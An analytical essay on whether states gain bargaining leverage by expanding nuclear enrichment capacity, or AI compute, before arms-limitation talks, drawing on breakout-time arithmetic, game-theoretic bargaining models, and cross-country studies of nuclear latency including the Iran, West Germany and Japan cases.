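# Building up nuclear or AI capacity to gain leverage before arms-limitation talks

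## Latent capacity and how it becomes something to trade

Governments sometimes negotiate limits on technologies they consider dangerous, such as warships, missiles, the material for nuclear bombs or, in proposals of the past few years, the most capable AI systems. A state that expects such talks may expand its own capacity first. It then has more to trade away and more leverage, which is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose more if talks failed. A party's fallback is what it expects to have if there is no agreement, and a build-up is an attempt to improve one's own fallback or worsen the other side's. Iran, with uranium, and North Korea, with plutonium and later uranium, are the usual examples, though how far either government was bargaining remains in dispute. Anyone designing an agreement needs to know whether building up first leads to better terms, and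 whether the parties can arrange their talks so that it does not.

Such a build-up increases a state's latent capacity, meaning the facilities, material and skill that would let it produce a weapon, or a dangerous AI system, that it has not yet produced. Scholars of nuclear weapons define this capacity differently. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count a state as latent once it runs a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing reactor fuel, the two ways to get bomb material. By that definition, 32 states have had latent capacity at some point. Ten of them built nuclear weapons, 17 more had a weapons program at some point, and five never had one. Pilat, in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, uses a broader definition that includes expertise, even the tacit kind that engineers pick up by doing the work. The broader definition is probably better for thinking about bargaining, because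 a state that hands over its centrifuges still has its engineers' knowledge.

### Enrichment, reprocessing and breakout time

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually with gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin a uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts to the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them and pass the richer gas from each to the next. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while weapon designers prefer 90 percent or more.

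Going from 5 to 90 percent sounds like nearly the whole journey, but it is the smaller part of it. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which 7 are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to strip out about 860 of the other atoms, which leaves 140. Going on to 20 percent means removing another 105 or so, and going from there to 60 percent about 23. The last step, from 60 to 90 percent, removes only four. (A real plant also loses some uranium-235 in its waste, which this sketch ignores.)

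Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and exact calculations support the sketch. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren calculates that uranium enriched to 5 percent has already had 71 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and uranium at 60 percent has had 97 percent. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute used a spreadsheet by Richard Garwin, a designer of the first hydrogen bomb test, to calculate the work needed to produce a kilogram of 90 percent uranium. It takes about 170 units starting from natural uranium but fewer than 18 starting from uranium just below 20 percent, so roughly nine tenths of the work is done before uranium reaches 20 percent.

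The alternative to enriched uranium is plutonium. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which stays in the used fuel. Reprocessing separates it out chemically. This route requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, and Holdren rates reprocessing as more demanding, more dangerous and harder to conceal than enrichment.

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the decision to do so, to make enough material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a standard measure of "enough", the significant quantity. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* explains, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium at 20 percent or above. At weapons grade that comes to about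 28 kilograms of metal. The calculation is then a division:

breakout time = separative work still to do ÷ separative work the plant can do in a year

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did this sum for Iran in 2015 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. One bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,000 units. Iran had about 9,000 simple centrifuges running, each good for at most one unit a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives a little over half a year, or six to seven months. Doubling the number of machines halves the time. So does a stock of partly enriched uranium, and a richer stock shortens it much further, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) names the size and the enrichment level of the stockpile alongside the capacity of the plant. Applying the figures of Holdren and Garwin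 to the same 9,000-unit plant gives, in round numbers:

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Work left for one bomb | Time at 9,000 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7%) | none | 5,000 units | 6 to 7 months |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 71% | 1,600 units | 2 months |
| Just below 20% | 90% | 500 units | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 97% | 140 units | 6 days |

These are best cases for the state breaking out, since they assume that every machine works perfectly and that the state has enough starting material. They also count only the time needed to produce the fissile material. According to Holdren, estimates of the additional time Iran would need to build the weapon itself run from a month to a year.

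Lyman (2025), in *Iran can still build nuclear weapons without further enrichment*, argues that 90 percent enrichment is the wrong endpoint for measuring breakout time, because a bomb-maker can use 60 percent enriched uranium as it is, though the device would be larger and heavier. Holdren agrees on the physics. If they are right, a state with enough 60 percent material has no breakout time left to measure, but it still has to convert the uranium to metal and build the device.

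Negotiators care about breakout time because it determines how long other countries would have to react. Heinonen estimated that inspectors would notice an open breakout attempt within about two weeks. If the state tried to hide it, laboratory analysis and follow-up sampling could take three months or more. A breakout time of six or seven months would then leave only three or four for diplomacy, sanctions or force.

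### Build, hedge or bargain

A government might expand a program like this because it wants the bomb. It might also be hedging, which means keeping a weapon option open whether or not it ever trades that option away. Forecasters in the 1960s had expected dozens of nuclear powers. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, counted hedging among the things states did instead of arming, and placed it between pursuing a weapon and rolling a program back. The third reason is to bargain, by acquiring something the government can give up in return for concessions from others. Matthew Wald, writing about Iran's 60 percent uranium, covered all three reasons: the program was a way to build a weapon, a way to shorten the time to one, or an effort to gain power and influence.

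When Whitlark and Mehta compared latent states statistically, rivalries, alliances and economic capacity explained which states acquired the technology. Energy needs generally did not, although governments usually cite electricity as their reason, sometimes truthfully. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows states without nuclear weapons to enrich uranium, so a government can get a long way towards a bomb without breaking any rule or deciding, even privately, what the capacity is for.

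A uranium enrichment plant's equipment reveals little about its purpose, because the plant does the same kind of work whatever its product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares such a plant to a pump that can lift a lot of water a little way or a little water a long way. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges needed to fuel one large power reactor could instead enrich enough uranium for about 15 crude bombs a year, or roughly twice as many of a more efficient design.

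So outsiders have to infer the motive from behavior. A state that is bargaining has reason to expand its program when talks stall and slow it when they move, while a bomb program would more likely follow its engineering schedule. A bargainer also needs publicity, because other states won't make concessions to stop a program they haven't heard of. A government bent on a weapon would rather they found out too late, as they nearly did with Iraq and did with North Korea's newer centrifuge plant. It also matters whether the state can easily reverse a step. Uranium kept as gas can be returned to a lower enrichment or sent out of the country, but uranium metal is most of the way to a bomb core. Finally, a bargainer has to state its terms at some point. In 1977 a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, announced that his country would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and added that the decision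 depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, opens with that speech as a plain example of a threat with stated terms.

In April 2021 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, two days after saboteurs hit its main enrichment plant at Natanz and during talks in Vienna on reviving the 2015 nuclear deal. The head of its atomic agency said on state television that production was running at 9 grams an hour and would fall to 5. *Why is Iran producing 60 per cent-enriched uranium?*, an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), interpreted this as a political message. It argued that Iran cared more about showing it could make the material than about having it, and could still return to the deal without technical difficulty.

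That reading was sensible given the evidence that month. But it rested partly on the premise that 60 percent uranium is no use in a bomb, which Lyman and Holdren both reject, and by mid-2025 the token output had grown into a stockpile of more than 400 kilograms. SIPRI may still have been right about the motive in 2021, because a state that starts enriching to send a message can end up keeping the material as a hedge if no one offers a deal for it.

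Offers to trade are an unreliable sign too. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, argues that a government set on a bomb may negotiate to escape sanctions or an attack, or to protect the plants it has. Volpe also doubts that any state funds a nuclear program just to collect bargaining chips. Japan and North Korea started making plutonium for quite different purposes, and both later used it in campaigns to influence the United States. Holdren similarly concludes that Iran's centrifuges most likely served a combination of purposes: a weapon option, insurance against losing Russian fuel, and a start on fueling future reactors. These mixed motives make it hard to judge whether build-ups are worthwhile as a source of leverage. If a state would have built a plant anyway, any concession it later wins for closing the plant is little evidence that building it for the sake of the concession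 would have been worthwhile.

### From capacity to leverage

Capacity brings leverage most directly by making the absence of a deal worse for the other side. Fuhrmann lists what a rival stands to lose when another state arms: freedom to use force against it, safety from accidents and unauthorized launches, and some political standing at home for the leader who let it happen. Whitlark and Mehta expect the threat to matter most to a rival with stronger conventional forces, because even a few bombs would cancel much of that superiority. The threat can also work on allies. Volpe describes how West Germany, Italy, Australia and South Korea used the prospect of their own bomb to press Washington for military help and firmer defense commitments, and how Japan used it to bargain for the return of Okinawa. Conceding to such a threat makes sense only if the promise of restraint in return is believable,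 and Volpe argues that this promise gets harder to believe as capacity grows.

A state can also bargain by giving up capacity. It can switch off centrifuges, ship out uranium or close a plant, and inspectors can check that it has. These concessions are easiest when the state built the capacity in order to trade it away, because it loses nothing it needed. A state building for this purpose wants equipment that is conspicuous and easy to dismantle, nearly the opposite of what a hedger would choose.

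Existing capacity also sets the starting point for bargaining over limits. Shortly before the 2015 deal, the press reported that Iran would keep about 6,500 working centrifuges. That was a cut, because Iran then had 9,000 running and another 9,000 idle. Heinonen calculated that it would still leave a breakout time of seven to nine months, less than the year the American government wanted. If Iran had entered the talks with 1,000 centrifuges, a limit of 6,500 would have looked like permission to expand. The incentive to build is even more direct when limits are explicitly proportional to what each side already has, because every extra machine raises its owner's limit.

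Finally, no agreement can take back the knowledge a state gains from a build-up. In June 2025, American bombs destroyed Iran's plant for turning uranium gas into metal, but Lyman thinks building a small replacement would not be daunting, since Iran already knows how to do the conversion. Knowledge from research on better centrifuges also lasts, and it shortens any later breakout. Such knowledge permanently improves a state's position if talks fail, so the other side may have to lower its demands. But the state cannot trade the knowledge away, and because it remains after the machines are gone, it makes every promise of restraint slightly less reliable.

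But the build-up itself is risky. Whitlark and Mehta list economic sanctions, sabotage, cyberattacks and bombing among the measures the United States has threatened or used against suspected weapons programs. A state that expands its program to bargain cannot count on others to distinguish it from one that wants a weapon.

The AI counterpart of enrichment capacity is compute, the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares chips to centrifuges and training a model to enrichment. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes two limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and releasing a trained model spreads the capability in a way that has no direct nuclear parallel. The concept of breakout time still applies, meaning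 the time a state would need to reach a forbidden AI capability. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while their stocks of compute keep growing. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. If both keep the agreement, that time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

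## What bargaining models predict

Game theorists have reduced this kind of bargaining to a few numbers and strict assumptions. Their models can show when building first would benefit a government, but not what any real government was thinking. When two models give different answers, the reason is usually something a historian could check.

### Splitting the surplus

The simplest model treats the talks as a division of something worth 1 in total. Each side has a fallback, and the two fallbacks add up to less than 1, because failure leaves both sides with costs such as an arms race or a war scare. The gap between that sum and 1 is the surplus that an agreement would create. If the two sides bargain equally well, each gets its own fallback plus half the surplus, which simplifies to:

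builder's share = ½ × (1 + builder's fallback − rival's fallback)

Suppose a deal is worth 1 in total, and the builder's fallback is 0.20 and the rival's is 0.40. The surplus is 0.40, and splitting it equally gives the builder 0.40 and the rival 0.60. If the builder spends 0.04 on extra capacity before the talks open, its own fallback rises by 0.05 because it would be a little safer without a deal. The rival's falls by 0.15 because it would have to live next to a state closer to a bomb. Both fallbacks are now 0.25, so each side gets 0.50, and the builder nets 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46.

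The rival can do the same sum. If its build-up has the same cost and effects, the net results are as follows, with the builder's first in each pair:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Builder holds back | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.30 and 0.66 |
| Builder builds | 0.46 and 0.50 | 0.36 and 0.56 |

The builder and the rival each gain 0.06 by building, whatever the other does, so both build. The shares return to 0.40 and 0.60, and each side has wasted 0.04. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if neither had built. Failed talks would also do more harm than before, because the fallbacks have dropped to 0.10 and 0.30.

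In general, a build-up is worthwhile when it costs less than half the sum of what it adds to the builder's fallback and what it takes from the rival's. Harm to the rival counts as much as improvement at home, and in this example it accounts for three quarters of the leverage. A plant that was useless to its owner could therefore still be worth building if it worsened the rival's fallback enough. A rival can also remove the incentive to build by making itself harder to hurt. If the build-up took only 0.02 from the rival's fallback, the builder would spend 0.04 to gain 0.035.

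The model assumes that both sides know what each would get without a deal, that they always reach a deal and keep it, and that nobody reacts to the build-up except by offering better terms. If agreed limits stayed the same after large, visible changes in capacity, the model's central claim that the terms depend on these fallbacks would be wrong.

### The risk of attack

The rival might respond to a build-up by bombing it. Suppose an attack leaves the builder with 0.10, from which it still has to subtract the 0.04 it spent. If q is the chance of an attack, building alone is worth:

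0.50 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q − 0.04 = 0.46 − 0.40q

Holding back is worth 0.40, so building becomes the worse choice once the chance of an attack exceeds 15 percent. If a government expects its rival to build too, holding back is worth only 0.30, and the threshold rises to 20 percent.

A fixed chance of attack is a crude assumption, though, since the rival presumably decides whether to attack based on how much the build-up would harm it. Debs and Monteiro (2014) model that decision in *Known Unknowns*. They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a government can decline to make. Earlier theorists had blamed preventive wars on economic growth, which shifts power whether or not anyone intends it. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, its threat to attack before the investment matures deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the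 investment can stay hidden, a state may be tempted to present a finished weapon as a fait accompli, and a rival that understands this may attack without conclusive evidence.

A variation on the worked example shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose a finished bomb would cut the rival's share from 0.60 to 0.10, while attacking first would leave the rival with 0.45. If the rival puts the probability of a secret program at m, waiting is worth 0.60 − 0.50m, so it attacks once m exceeds 30 percent. At that threshold, there is still a 70 percent chance that the target has no program.

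The modest build-up in the first example leaves the rival with 0.50, which is better than the 0.45 it would get from a war, so the rival should bargain if it is confident that the builder isn't hiding more capacity. A state that wants leverage therefore has to show the capacity it has built and also show that it has no more hidden, and the second is much harder to show.

A preventive war over a program that the attacker could see clearly at every stage would count against Debs and Monteiro's model. Even in theory, visibility may not be enough to prevent war. In Jackson and Morelli's *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (2007), countries choose their levels of arms and then decide whether to fight. Unless the cost of war is very low or very high, every equilibrium includes some doves, some hawks and some states that arm to deter, and every period carries some risk of war. The two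 results probably differ because of timing. Debs and Monteiro let one state strike before the other's investment takes effect, while Jackson and Morelli's countries have already armed when they decide whether to fight.

### Small steps and sudden jumps

A state might avoid an attack by never doing anything large enough to be worth a war. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, gives the theory behind this tactic. An old problem with appeasement is that a concession that strengthens the other state lets it demand more later, and no promise to stop is believable. One might expect the conceding state to fight immediately, before its position gets worse.

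In Fearon's game, two states share a territory. In each period, one proposes a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each side's odds in a war depend on how much territory it held in the previous period, so making a concession slightly worsens a state's odds in the next period. Both states have complete information and are risk-averse over territory.

Under these conditions the states never fight, as long as the odds of winning change smoothly with the territory held and the states can divide it as finely as they like. Each period the demanding state takes a slice just small enough that the other would rather lose it than fight. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, next period counts for 90 percent as much as this one, and the harm a war does to the yielding state equals the value of holding all the territory for one period. Fearon's equation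 then gives a slice of one percentage point. Losing that point forever hurts the yielding state as much as delaying the harm of war by one period helps it. Starting from an even split, the yielding state loses all its territory in 50 periods without a war.

How far the concessions go depends on how much extra territory improves the odds of winning a war. If the effect is small, they stop at a stable division, but if it is large, the demanding state can gradually eliminate the other. Fearon finds that these patterns depend very little on who makes the offers or in what order.

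War becomes possible when the odds of winning can shift suddenly. Fearon's example is land beyond a river or mountain range, where gaining a foothold makes the next attack much easier. A state may fight to stop its rival from crossing, because the rival cannot commit to demanding no more once it is across. Powell (2006) argues that the same commitment problem lies behind preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over things that bring future power, such as Czechoslovakia at the time of the Munich crisis. War is also possible when the smallest available concession is still large, since a patient state may prefer fighting to making it.

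Fearon's model does not treat arming as a choice, so it applies to a build-up only by analogy. Adding a few hundred centrifuges a year looks like a gradual shift in power, as does the steady fall in catch-up time during the AI pause in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb looks more like a sudden jump. If the analogy holds, a state can accumulate leverage for a long time in steps that nobody would fight over, and should become most cautious just before the step that would shift power sharply. A war between well-informed governments over something easy to divide, begun while power was shifting gradually, would count against the theory.

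### When the prospect of talks encourages arming

The models discussed so far take the talks as given. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) examine how expecting talks affects the decision to arm. War is in effect the punishment for arming and entering a dispute, so anything that makes war less likely once a dispute has started also reduces the expected punishment.

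Their model has two equally placed players disputing a prize worth 1. Each secretly decides whether to arm, then demands a share. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it demanded plus half of whatever is left over, as in the worked example. If the demands are incompatible, the players fight a war, which destroys part of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning if both or neither armed, but if only one armed, that player is more likely to win.

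Because arming is secret, it cannot deter anyone. If everyone expected peace, a player could save the cost of arming without anyone knowing, but if nobody armed, a player could arm in secret and win. So in equilibrium each player arms with some probability between zero and one. Suppose a war destroys 20 percent of the prize, an armed player beats an unarmed one 80 percent of the time, and arming costs 9 percent of the prize's value. Without talks, the paper's formulas give a 50 percent chance that each side arms. Unarmed players ask for little, so war breaks out only when both have armed, which happens 25 percent of the time.

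With these numbers, players do equally well by arming or not arming when an armed player has a 50 percent chance of ending up in a war. If direct talks allow two armed players to settle 10 percent of the time, an armed player's chance of war would fall to 45 percent at the old rate of arming, and arming would become the better choice. Players therefore arm more often, until each side arms about 56 percent of the time and an armed player's chance of war is back at 50 percent. The overall chance of war is then 28 percent. The talks settle some disputes that would have ended in war, but they also lead to enough additional arming that war becomes more likely overall.

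A mediator can do better by controlling what each player learns about the other. Each player privately tells the mediator whether it is armed, and the mediator then proposes a settlement. The mediator usually offers an armed player facing an unarmed one 64 percent of the prize, but about 9 percent of the time it proposes an even split. An armed player offered an even split cannot tell whether its opponent is unarmed or also armed, and is only just willing to accept. This makes arming less attractive, because unarmed players do better on average than they would if they had to reveal their weakness to the other side, while armed players do no better than they would by fighting.

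| | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Joint value after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 0.86 |
| Direct talks | 56% | 28% | 0.84 |
| Confidential mediator | 44% | 17% | 0.89 |

The mediator in this model enters only after the players have armed and does not try to discourage arming. Even so, Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no institution without money to spend or inside information could do better, including one set up specifically to reduce arming. The mediator must be willing to quit when both players say they are strong, because otherwise weak players would have nothing to lose by claiming to be strong. Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had taken part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war, told the researchers that a credible threat to quit also matters in practice.

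The main theorem covers only a middle range of arming costs, which is narrow with the numbers above (about 0.08 to 0.10). The model also assumes that arming is secret, which is a poor fit for a bargaining chip, so it probably applies better to the reserves a government keeps quiet about while it negotiates over the rest. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would increase or reduce arming, which is unfortunate, since most proposals for limiting dangerous technologies rely on inspections.

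Testing the theory would require looking beyond disputes that reach the negotiating table, because talks do reduce the chance of war in those disputes. The harm from expecting talks would appear as extra arming and extra disputes. Meirowitz and colleagues cite one real-world parallel, a 2008 study by Kuperman with evidence that the expectation of humanitarian intervention had emboldened weaker groups to start fights with stronger opponents. It would count against the theory if states that came to expect direct talks armed no more than similar states that did not.

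### Payment for not building

If the rival can see what a build-up would achieve, it could offer the better terms in advance. In the worked example, building alone gives the builder a net 0.46 and leaves the rival with 0.50, because construction uses up 0.04. If the plant is left unbuilt, the two sides can share that 0.04. Any deal that gives the builder between 0.46 and 0.50, and the rival the remaining 0.54 to 0.50, leaves neither side worse off than a build-up would.

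*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models nuclear weapons in a game where two states bargain indefinitely and one of them can pay to become more powerful. This potential builder does not build and gets no concessions if the other state can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if the weapons are so expensive that it would never build them. Between these extremes, the other state immediately offers concessions in proportion to what the program would be worth, and the potential builder accepts them.

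Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's blog post about an earlier version of the model, explains why a state that receives concessions need not build the bomb anyway. The concessions continue only while the state does not build, and they give it more than it would get by paying for the weapons. The other state keeps making concessions because the first would start building if they stopped. The post names Libya, South Korea and Australia as places where such agreements worked.

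In these models, leverage comes from the ability to build, which weakens the case for building before talks. A government that everyone already believes capable of a build-up should be able to win concessions without paying for one. It would need to start construction only if others doubted its ability or willingness to build.

In the model, more capacity also helps a potential builder only up to a point. Latent capacity makes it cheaper to finish a bomb, which at first makes the threat to build one believable. Beyond that point, the rival has to concede almost the full value of the bomb to prevent it, hardly any of the savings from not building are left to share, and attack starts to look better than concessions. The blog post concludes that a potential builder does best when the cost of the weapons is low enough to bear but high enough to make it reluctant to build them. In a talk summarized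 in Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, Spaniel makes the related point that policies that raise the cost of nuclear weapons can benefit both sides, including the potential builder.

Spaniel's basic model leaves out secret building. When the rival is unsure what the state can do or has already done, Spaniel finds that the rival's best offer may leave some chance of a nuclear program, because an offer generous enough to satisfy every possible type of state would concede too much. In Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, Spaniel concludes that any explanation of proliferation has to explain why bargaining failed. That makes the theory hard to refute with a single case, because one can always attribute the failure to some uncertainty. Stronger evidence against it would be a series of states that had affordable, well-understood nuclear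 options and no reason to fear attack, received no concessions, and still did not build.

Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance*, are much less optimistic about immediate deals. Their model follows a nuclear program over time as outsiders judge how close it is to success. A deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one. It is most likely early, when the program is rudimentary, or late, when outsiders believe the program is nearly finished.

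The threat of sanctions enforces a deal made early in a state's program, and the threat of immediate conflict enforces one made late. Neither threat enforces a deal in between, perhaps because the program has become too valuable for sanctions to hold the state to a promise but does not yet look dangerous enough for anyone to go to war over it. The late deal is also more generous to the state than the early one, even though the threat behind it is harsher. A state that expects to get the late deal will refuse an early one and keep building.

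This is the strongest case for building first in any of these models. In the worked example, a government that expects to net 0.46 by building will turn down an early offer of 0.45, even though that is well above the 0.40 it would otherwise have got. A 10 percent chance of attack while it builds lowers the value of waiting to 0.42, which makes the same offer attractive.

Bas and Coe tested their predictions against the history of nuclear deals and found support for them. The evidence would have counted against the predictions if deals had clustered among states with half-finished programs, or if late deals had been on terms no better than early ones.

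### Threat and assurance

After watching West Germany, Japan and other allies bargain with their nuclear potential, the Central Intelligence Agency predicted in 1975 that more states would exploit a position near the nuclear threshold. Volpe starts from that prediction and asks how close to the threshold a state should be, given that added capacity strengthens its threat but weakens its promise of restraint. The state needs both, because a rival has no reason to make concessions if it does not fear the program or if it expects the program to continue regardless. Volpe (2017) describes this trade-off as a dilemma between showing resolve and signaling restraint.

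Two things make the promise harder to believe as a program grows. With each technical step, the state has to do more to convince others that its intentions are peaceful. Programs also become harder to reverse as they mature, presumably because budgets, careers and political reputations come to depend on them. Volpe therefore expects a state to bargain best when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, which Volpe calls the "Goldilocks zone". The threat is too remote before that stage, and further capacity brings diminishing returns after it. According to the New Books Network's summary, Volpe's 2023 book *Leveraging Latency* applies the argument to how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran bargained with superpowers.

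Volpe makes the case in words, but it is easy to add to the worked example. Allow the builder a second build-up with the same cost and effects as the first, and suppose that the rival signs only if it believes the promise of restraint. If it does not, each side is left with its fallback. The chances in the fourth column are invented:

| Build-ups | Builder's share with a deal | Builder's fallback | Chance the rival believes the promise | Expected result after costs |
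|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 0.40 |
| One | 0.50 | 0.25 | 95% | 0.45 |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.43 |

One build-up is better than none or two, as Volpe predicts, but this result depends on how quickly the rival stops believing the state's promise. If the rival still believed it more than about 76 percent of the time after a second build-up, building up twice would be better than stopping at one. The trade-off therefore makes a middling capacity best only if Volpe is also right that trust drops sharply soon after a state learns to make fissile material. Inspections might slow that drop by giving the rival more than the state's word to rely on.

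Spaniel also finds an advantage in a middling position, but for a different reason. In Spaniel's model, a state that can build a bomb too cheaply gets no concessions because its rival would rather attack, whereas in Volpe's, the rival refuses because it expects the state to break its promise. One could tell these explanations apart by whether the rival then prepared for war or asked for more inspections and the dismantling of plants.

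The conflict with Bas and Coe is more serious. They expect states that seem close to a bomb to get the best terms, but Volpe expects those states' promises of restraint to be the least believable. Volpe thinks a state is in the ideal position when it has just started its first enrichment plant, which may well fall in the middle period when Bas and Coe expect few deals. They disagree about what makes a promise hold. Volpe argues that the state has to make its own restraint convincing, which becomes harder as its program grows. Bas and Coe argue that a late deal holds because the other side is ready to fight as soon as the state breaks it. If states far beyond their first enrichment plant have regularly won larger concessions than newcomers, that would be strong evidence against Volpe's account. If the newcomers did better, a government that refuses an early deal in the hope of a richer one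 later is making a mistake.

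## Comparisons across countries: does latent capacity bring concessions?

It is hard to tell from history whether newcomers or nearly nuclear states get better deals, because most of the large statistical comparisons do not measure what political scientists call compellence, which means getting another state to change course. Building up before arms talks is a form of compellence, since the builder wants a concession it would not otherwise get. Most of the comparisons cover deterrence, which means keeping another state from acting, or outcomes such as United Nations votes and troop deployments, which *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* places on the border between the two.

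### Rivals, allies and overtures

*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) reports the most pessimistic result. It compares several measures of latent capacity with a range of military and bargaining outcomes, and concludes that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence." Mehta and Whitlark expected the capacity Iran kept under the 2015 deal to do its economy and security more harm than good. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) concludes that the program had invited the attack. But by then Iran had far more capacity than the deal allowed, so this was not quite the situation Mehta and Whitlark were assessing.

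In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) reaches a more favorable but conditional conclusion. Fuhrmann and a group of nuclear engineers identified about 250 enrichment and reprocessing sites in 33 countries. One test measured how similarly pairs of rival states voted at the United Nations from 1946 to 2010. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a pair's voting after one state gains the technology with the change in similar pairs where neither does. The test also separated restrained programs, which only hedge, from programs racing for a bomb.

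After a state with a restrained program gained the technology, its votes and its rival's became 8 to 12 percent more similar, an effect that lasted at least six years. If the state was racing for a bomb, the votes became 10 to 32 percent less similar. Restrained states also had fewer international crises, and their rivals were less likely to build nuclear weapons. Restrained states that were American allies eventually hosted more American troops. States racing for a bomb ran a significant risk of preventive attack and of setting off an arms race.

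Different definitions of latency probably explain little of this disagreement. Whitlark and Mehta later counted 32 latent states, almost the same number as Fuhrmann, and both counts are based on enrichment and reprocessing plants. Fuhrmann attributes the disagreement to earlier studies' failure to identify the conditions under which latency helps. For example, suppose two thirds of new latent states are restrained and gain 10 percent on some measure, while the other third are racing and lose 20 percent. The average effect would be zero, even though every state gained or lost. If rivals mostly threaten and attack the states that are racing, the same pooled data would also show latent states attracting more coercion.

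The results also changed when Mehta and Whitlark studied cooperation instead of conflict. *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark, 2022) used event data, which are records of individual dealings between governments. States with openly acknowledged, laboratory-scale plants received more cooperative overtures from the United States. States that tried to keep their plants secret, whether at laboratory scale or at the more advanced pilot stage, received fewer. An overture is not yet a concession, however. Whitlark and Mehta suggest that Washington may offer cooperation partly to have something it can later take away, and that latent states may be slow to respond for that reason.

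Fuhrmann's voting result has a similar problem. It shows that two rivals moved closer together, but not which of them moved. The figure would be the same if the rival gave in or if the latent state softened its own policies to reassure the rival, as Fuhrmann's theory says it should. So part of the 8 to 12 percent may reflect concessions by the latent state. The troop deployments are better evidence of concessions to latent states, because allies had asked for such commitments. Fuhrmann attributes the deployments to growing American worry that the ally would build a bomb. But a growing threat to the ally might explain both its reprocessing plant and the additional American soldiers.

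The line between restraint and racing is also hard to draw. Fuhrmann classified programs by what each state was doing, but a rival responds to what it believes the state is doing. He acknowledges that officials of the same government can disagree about this, as Israelis have about Iran. He also regards the statistics as secondary to the book's case studies.

Compellence by states that already have nuclear weapons is a useful benchmark. Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Standoffs* finds that such states rarely succeed with compellent threats, even against an opponent with a smaller arsenal. A potential bomb would probably work no better than a real one, except that a latent state can still offer a promise not to build. This is a reason for care in applying results on deterrence to arms talks, where that promise is most of what the other side wants.

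### West Germany and Japan

According to Volpe's *Leveraging Latency*, which studies concessions directly, some states won concessions from superpowers over the past seven decades by threatening to acquire nuclear weapons, but many others tried and failed. The book's four case studies can show how such a threat works, but not how often it succeeds. The two cases about American allies, West Germany and Japan, are more encouraging than the others for a state considering a buildup.

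West Germany had a strong chemical industry, research reactors and, by around 1960, engineers working on gas centrifuges. In 1954 it had already promised its allies not to make nuclear weapons on its soil. In the 1960s it could still withhold a broader promise, its signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wanted a firm American commitment to its defense, a say over NATO's nuclear weapons and freedom for its civilian nuclear industry.

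West Germany got part of what it wanted. The United States dropped its plan for a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet, which the West German government had strongly supported, but gave West Germany a permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also allowed civilian enrichment. West Germany signed it in November 1969, and a few months later joined Britain and the Netherlands in a venture to enrich uranium with centrifuges.

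Whitlark and Mehta describe this as a hard bargain that West Germany drove with its latent capacity. But they also cite a 2015 article in which Gene Gerzhoy argues that Washington used West Germany's dependence on American protection to end its nuclear ambitions. Both accounts can be right. The prospect of a German bomb made failing to reach a deal worse for Washington, but failure would have been much worse for West Germany, which would have faced the Soviet Union without American protection. That probably explains why West Germany settled for consultation rather than a share in control of the weapons.

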